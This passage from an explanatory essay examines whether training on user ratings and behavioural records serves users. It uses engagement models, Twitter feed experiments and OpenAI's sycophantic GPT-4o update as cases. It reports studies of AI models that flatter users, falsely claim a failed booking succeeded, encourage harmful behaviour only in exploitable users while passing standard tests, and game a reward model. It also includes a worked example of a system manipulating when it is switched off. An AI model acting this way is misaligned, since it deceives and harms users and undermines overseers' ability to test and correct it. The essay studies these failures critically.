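When p is 0.58, the gap is about 0.32, a slight preference for bluntness. A model trained to get the highest score will write bluntly to everyone, which suits 58 percent of clients overall but only 10 percent of those in the second country. If the firm had recorded each client's country, the gap would have been about 2.2 in favour of bluntness in the first country and about 2.2 against it in the second, and the model could have suited 90 percent of clients in both.

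The combined figure would be the same if every client were nearly indifferent to the choice of letter, even though here the choice matters a great deal to almost everyone. Asking a million more clients would measure the 58 percent more precisely, but it would not distinguish between these two cases.

This is the main reason to collect preferences from many countries and record who gave them. One example is Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset (2024), which Suh and colleagues describe as examining how well language models match the opinions of people around the world. Such data can reveal disagreements that data from one country would miss or an average would hide. It can't resolve those disagreements, and country is a crude way to group people. If the blunt and tactful clients were each split equally between the same two countries, recording nationality wouldn't help tell them apart, and the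 firm would have to ask each client or learn from that client's earlier choices.

Ye and colleagues argue that combined feedback is one reason general models favour typical answers over minority and individual views. Binz and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Almost every model became worse at predicting people. The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. The loss grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over successive generations of instruction-following Qwen models.

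Assistants' less varied answers can't be the whole explanation, because their single best guess about what a person would choose also became less accurate. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a model to give correct answers makes it worse at predicting people who reason badly. The training that makes an assistant helpful may therefore weaken some of its understanding of its users.

When Chiron estimated personality traits, its scores varied 57 percent as much as people's own, compared with 38 to 41 percent for the three leading general assistants. But the Qwen model that Chiron started from had already reached 52 percent, so most of Chiron's lead on this measure came from the choice of starting model and not from the data on human behaviour.

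### New people, new groups and new questions

The gains are most reliable for new people in familiar situations. Oh and Gobet found that a trained model with 0.6 billion parameters could predict the choices of new participants in the Psych-101 experiments as well as their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. More data of the same kind brought smaller and smaller improvements. The first doubling of the number of participants reduced their largest model's loss by 0.016, and the fourth reduced it by 0.008.

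New experiments were harder for the trained models. All fourteen beat the best untrained model on familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 new ones. The comparison is a little unfair because the best untrained model was also one of the largest. Among the eight models compared most closely, the larger ones were clearly better on new experiments, where the gap between best and worst was 0.244, compared with 0.028 on familiar experiments.

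However, when Binz and colleagues tested Centaur in their 2026 paper on experiments in Psych-201 that were not in its training data, it predicted people's behaviour better than the model it was built from. The average improvement was 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. They did not present this as a reply to their critics, and it doesn't settle how Centaur makes its predictions. But a model that had only memorised patterns in particular experiments would be unlikely to outperform the original model on new ones.

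Tests described as "new" vary widely in how much they differ from the training data. Four of the questionnaires in Chiron's tests were absent from its training in prediction, but they ask about personality and career interests, as many of its training questionnaires do. Three of the four also appear in the data for its other task, measuring traits. The 26 and 71 percent improvements that Kolluri and colleagues found are probably a better guide to how quickly the benefit shrinks as tests become less like the training data.

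The evidence that these models work for new groups comes mostly from one country. Suh and colleagues report that their models also improved on groups missing from the training data, but all the groups were American. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 is strongly biased towards educated people in rich Western democracies, and that it leaves out any experiment that can't be put into words. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) makes the same point about Centaur's success, which covers only behaviour that text can capture. Text usually leaves out a client's hesitation on the telephone, for example.

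A firm with records of thousands of past clients could therefore expect training on them to help its assistant predict how a new client will respond to an ordinary settlement offer. It should compare the trained assistant with the newest general model, and with simply predicting that each client will do what most earlier clients did. The firm should have the assistant ask what the client wants before recommending anything if the dispute is unlike any in its records or the client comes from a community the firm has rarely served.

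## Whether records of user behaviour reveal what is good for people

Companies that run social networks and chatbots hold private records of what hundreds of millions of people clicked, rated and typed. Training on those records serves users only if the records match what people would want after thinking about it or living with the result. Companies can predict behaviour without knowing this, just as a law firm can correctly predict that a client will accept a settlement without knowing whether the client will be glad of it a year later.

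### An impulsive side and a reflective side

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right, so an empty bowl does not by itself show whether the guest wants more.

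Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who has a reflective side and an impulsive side, and who goes through a feed one item at a time. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to go on with probability q. Each item also takes time that would be worth W if the user spent it on something else. The impulsive side only reacts. With probability p, an item makes it want another, and the user moves on to the next item even if the reflective side wants to stop. They call p the content's "moreishness".

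A visit therefore has two phases. For an average of 1/(1 − q) items, the reflective side gains v − W per item. For another p/(1 − p) items, the user is only there because the impulsive side is hooked, and loses W on each. The averages for a whole visit are:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective side keeps the user away from the platform altogether.

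Suppose a video service has three feeds that differ only in how often they hook the user's impulsive side. In all three, v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.5.

| Feed | Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Videos watched per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Comedy clips | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Celebrity gossip | 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Users watch gossip the most and benefit from it the least. A service that treated viewing as a sign of what people want would promote the gossip feed. If it then made the gossip even harder to stop watching, viewing would rise to four videos per visit as p reached two-thirds, where the benefit is zero. Beyond that point, users would suddenly quit, which the service could not have predicted from its records.

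Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the documentaries became more absorbing and q rose to two-thirds, users would watch three per visit, the same as for comedy clips. The benefit would be 3 instead of 1, but the length of the visit wouldn't show the difference.

Moreishness isn't always bad either, because content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. If v were 2 + 2p, the benefit would peak at three videos per visit. A service that maximised viewing would push this to about 7.4 videos, where the benefit is again zero.

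The company in this model wants its users to be happy but fails because it assumes that people choose what they want, so giving it a kinder owner would not solve the problem. But the model assumes that a user's reflective side is always right about the user's interests and can forecast what a visit will be worth, and real people may be wrong about both.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether what people do on a real platform differs from what they say they want. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US users of Twitter, now called X, whose algorithm chose posts by predicting actions such as replying or lingering. For each user, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the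 user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said, for each post, whether they wanted to see others like it.

Overall, Twitter users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political choices less than the newest political posts, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The algorithm was therefore showing people political posts that held their attention better but that they said they wanted less.

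The political posts the algorithm selected were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, than the newest ones from accounts each person followed. They expressed more hostility to the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side. Comparing posts this way helps rule out the possibility that people had simply followed angry accounts.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the posts each person had rated best. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mostly because it had fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Asking people what they wanted therefore corrected one fault of engagement data but may have made another worse. Breaking ties between equally rated posts in favour of the less hostile one greatly reduced the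 hostility without showing people more posts from their own side.

The third feed could draw on only about 20 posts per person, half of them chosen by the algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might get a different result. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Chatbot companies can train directly on what users like. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

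OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, including rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has 80 percent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main reward's weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Training then favours flattery, even though users' tastes haven't changed and the main reward still has most of the weight.

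OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. A small group of users tried the new model, and the company looked at how they rated it, which answers they preferred and how they used it. The results were good, which isn't surprising, because the test relied partly on the same kind of rating that the company had used in training. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response, a decision it later described as wrong.

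OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to let more users try updates before release. In a fuller account a few days later, it added that it would test models for sycophancy before releasing them, and would block a release over bad behaviour even when tests with users looked good.

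The episode is strong evidence that ratings can mislead even a developer that has more of them than almost any other. It shows less clearly how much of the flattery came from training on ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI would have to train the same model again without the new reward to separate these causes.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

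Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied what might happen if a developer took this kind of training much further. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model acted as a therapist. Users who told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, rated it well if it encouraged them, so it learned to do that. The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting, but a few rounds of training on ratings changed its behaviour.

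Most real users of a therapy chatbot would probably not reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2 percent of the simulated users easy to exploit and gave the rest better judgement. The model learned to recognise the 2 percent from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them.

Training on user ratings favours a model that can tell which users reward which kind of answer. If 98 of 100 users reward sound advice and two reward encouragement, such a model pleases all 100, while one that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98. A company that watched only the average rating would see a small improvement.

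Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change in the model that targeted the 2 percent. Even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data, they did little to prevent the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by mentioning the bad weather in New York.

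When the researchers let the model reason before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Mythos 5 similarly found invalid justifications for attacking a software project.

The study shows what training on exploitable ratings can produce, but not how often this happens in real products. No real people took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They described one setting, in which users enjoyed a harmful action and then rated the chatbot better, as unrealistic.

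### What real users approve of and later regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million of users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and were more common when people discussed subjects such as relationships.

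In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who trained a model to earn thumbs-up ratings would therefore tend to encourage such conversations. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the riskier answer a higher score.

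In about 50 cases, people sent relatives or partners messages that Claude had drafted, and many soon regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, people acted on false beliefs that the conversation had encouraged, such as conspiracy theories, and most continued to hold those beliefs. A company that asked this second group for feedback a month later might still get good ratings.

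Sharma and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the high ratings. Some people may really want to hand a decision to someone else, and doing so isn't always bad for them. The study also can't show that the risky advice caused the good ratings, because people who ask for a ready-made message may rate answers differently from people who ask about spreadsheets.

### Asking later, and watching what people do

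*Position* (2026), which calls for language models that promote well-being, argues that ratings from a single session reward answers that comfort the user and agree with them. An answer that helps in the long run may be uncomfortable to read. If ratings fail because people give them too soon, developers could collect them later.

Waiting months for each rating would be slow, so *RLHS* (2025) shows the evaluator a prediction of what would happen if the user followed the answer, before the evaluator rates it. In the booking example, a user told that the trip was booked would probably rate the assistant well, but would not if shown that they would be at the airport without a ticket. In simulations of three advice tasks and in experiments with people, this training served users better than training on immediate ratings, and their satisfaction stayed high. But the method depends on predicting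 the consequences correctly, which is fairly easy for a missing ticket and much harder for a lawsuit that may last three years. *RLHS* warns that a simple simulation may not be enough for long, complicated processes.

People who defend behavioural data point out that ratings are also unreliable because people are polite, forget what they did and describe themselves as they would like to be. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users, gives the example of someone who thanks the assistant and gives up, so the rating looks good but the person buys nothing. It proposes learning from purchases, returns, edits, repeated requests and cancellations, because "actions carry no courtesy". Some of these actions also reveal problems that the user couldn't see at first, such as a fault that leads them to return a product two weeks later. The proposal is untested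 over long periods, and the study accepts that behaviour is biased too. It recommends trusting users' ratings only when they can check the result.

That rule matters a lot in law and medicine. A client can tell whether a letter is polite, but usually not whether it gives up a valuable claim. So a client's thumbs-up is useful evidence about the letter's tone but very weak evidence about the advice.

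The model of the impulsive and reflective user also suggests ways to make better use of records of behaviour. In the video service example, the reflective side wants two videos on average from every feed. If the service surveyed people about how much they had meant to watch, it would therefore find no unwanted documentaries, one unwanted comedy clip and 1.5 unwanted gossip videos. The service could also pause the feed now and then. If many people left as soon as it paused, the impulsive side had probably been keeping them there. If visits grew longer while fewer people came back, the content was probably becoming more moreish.

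Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising unwanted viewing, because a person who never visits a platform has no unwanted viewing there. They propose using a small amount of survey data to find out when the much larger record of behaviour can be trusted.

A company can also interpret each action in its context. Someone who closes a search page after five seconds may have found the answer or given up. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a model that judges whether each action is a good or bad sign, then uses these judgements to predict whether a user was satisfied with an AI summary of search results. Its developers rewarded it for correctly interpreting actions that could change the overall prediction, and ignored actions that made little difference. This should measure satisfaction better, but it would still count users who were satisfied because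 the summary flattered them.

### Whose interests the data serves

The owner of behavioural data decides what to measure and what to reward. Those choices can serve the user, the owner or someone else, and a single conversation may contain information about all three.

Corrections are probably the clearest record of a user's interests. If someone asks for a shorter letter and then complains that the assistant cut the one paragraph that mattered, the complaint shows what was wrong. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on such comments and on users' earlier conversations. The models served individual users better than strong alternatives did and also improved at reasoning.

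Meta's social chatbots are an example of training for the owner's goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used private conversations from Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to make its AI characters more engaging over 15 versions. Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and other models predicted what users would do, such as whether they would write again within ten minutes. In week-long tests, seven of eight new versions raised engagement. The best raised the breadth of engagement by 8.8 percent and its depth by 19.4 percent.

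Users also benefited. In tests during development, the share of conversations in which a character broke its creator's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent, and the characters refused far fewer harmless requests. Engagement may have risen because people enjoyed the characters more or because they found it harder to stop, and as the video example shows, measuring engagement alone isn't enough to tell which.

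The twelfth version also shows an advantage that owners have over users. It scored very well with a reward model trained on user conversations, but real engagement fell. Nie and colleagues noticed the gap, concluded that the version had learned to write replies that scored well but that people did not like, and made later versions more cautious. They could do this because Meta measures engagement directly and within days. If a version had been more engaging but worse for people, it would have looked like a success by the same measurements.

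People outside the conversation have the least influence, because they don't rate it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found in experiments that people who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic AI model became less willing to repair the relationship. The model mentioned the other person less often and said less about how they might see things. Even so, users rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return. If a husband asks for advice about an argument with his wife and gives the reply a thumbs-up, the company receives his rating but not her view of the advice.

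More ratings of the same kind won't correct this. The company would have to ask the people on the other side of these arguments, or have someone else judge whether the advice was fair to both sides.

### Whether preferences are the right target at all

The discussion so far assumes that people have settled preferences and that the difficulty is measuring them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even perfectly measured preferences would be the wrong target for a general assistant.

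Their main reason is that people form preferences from their values and reasons, often at the moment of choosing. Sometimes people can't rank their options at all. A client deciding between a lawsuit that would clear her name and a settlement that would let her move abroad may have no preference for an assistant to discover.

Preferences also change. If they change only because a person has learned new facts, an assistant can aim for what that person would want when well informed. But they can also change because the person takes up a new way of life or adapts to an oppressive or addictive environment, and then neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed. An assistant that talks to someone every day can cause such changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that measuring whether preferences are satisfied doesn't show whether an assistant respects what people want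 or changes it. Delayed ratings have the same problem, because a year with a flattering assistant could change how a person judges it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, agreed by the people it affects. A good assistant would admit that it may be wrong about what someone wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and consider other people's interests. Preferences would still be useful as evidence. When annotators choose the more helpful of two answers, they are already judging by a standard rather than saying which answer they would enjoy. The researchers also accept ordinary preference data for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are willing to weigh cost against comfort.

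On this view, expert judgements are a better source of specialised data than clicks. Law and medicine have standards for serving a client or patient, and an experienced lawyer can tell when advice falls short of them, even if the client is pleased with it. But professions write many of their own standards and may write them partly for their own benefit, which is one reason to include clients in deciding what an AI legal assistant should do.

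Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that an assistant trained to satisfy instructions will steer people towards instructions that are easy to satisfy, as the booking model did when it talked people out of travelling. The technical part of their proposal is to build systems that have no preference between one task and another, or between working and being switched off, so that they have nothing to gain from steering people. A serious objection is that such a system could still gain by choosing when the switch happens.

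Suppose a task goes well 90 percent of the time, and someone switches the system off at random in half of all cases. The task ends well in 45 percent of cases and badly in 5 percent. If the system could arrange to be switched off whenever the task was going badly, and in 44.4 percent of the other cases, it would still be off half the time, but the task would end well in 50 percent of cases and never badly. The system therefore does better by its own preferences if it manipulates the switch.

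Other critics worry about who decides when a standard overrides what a person wants. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the work of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, accepts that standards may sometimes override preferences. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI system can disempower people by replacing their value judgements with its own, however good its intentions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want assistants to respect people's autonomy, so the two sides disagree more about difficult cases than ordinary ones. If a client understands the cost of a lawsuit and still wants to sue, a good lawyer will usually help, even while thinking the settlement is better. The case is harder when the client wants to sue only because an assistant has spent months agreeing that the former partner is a villain.
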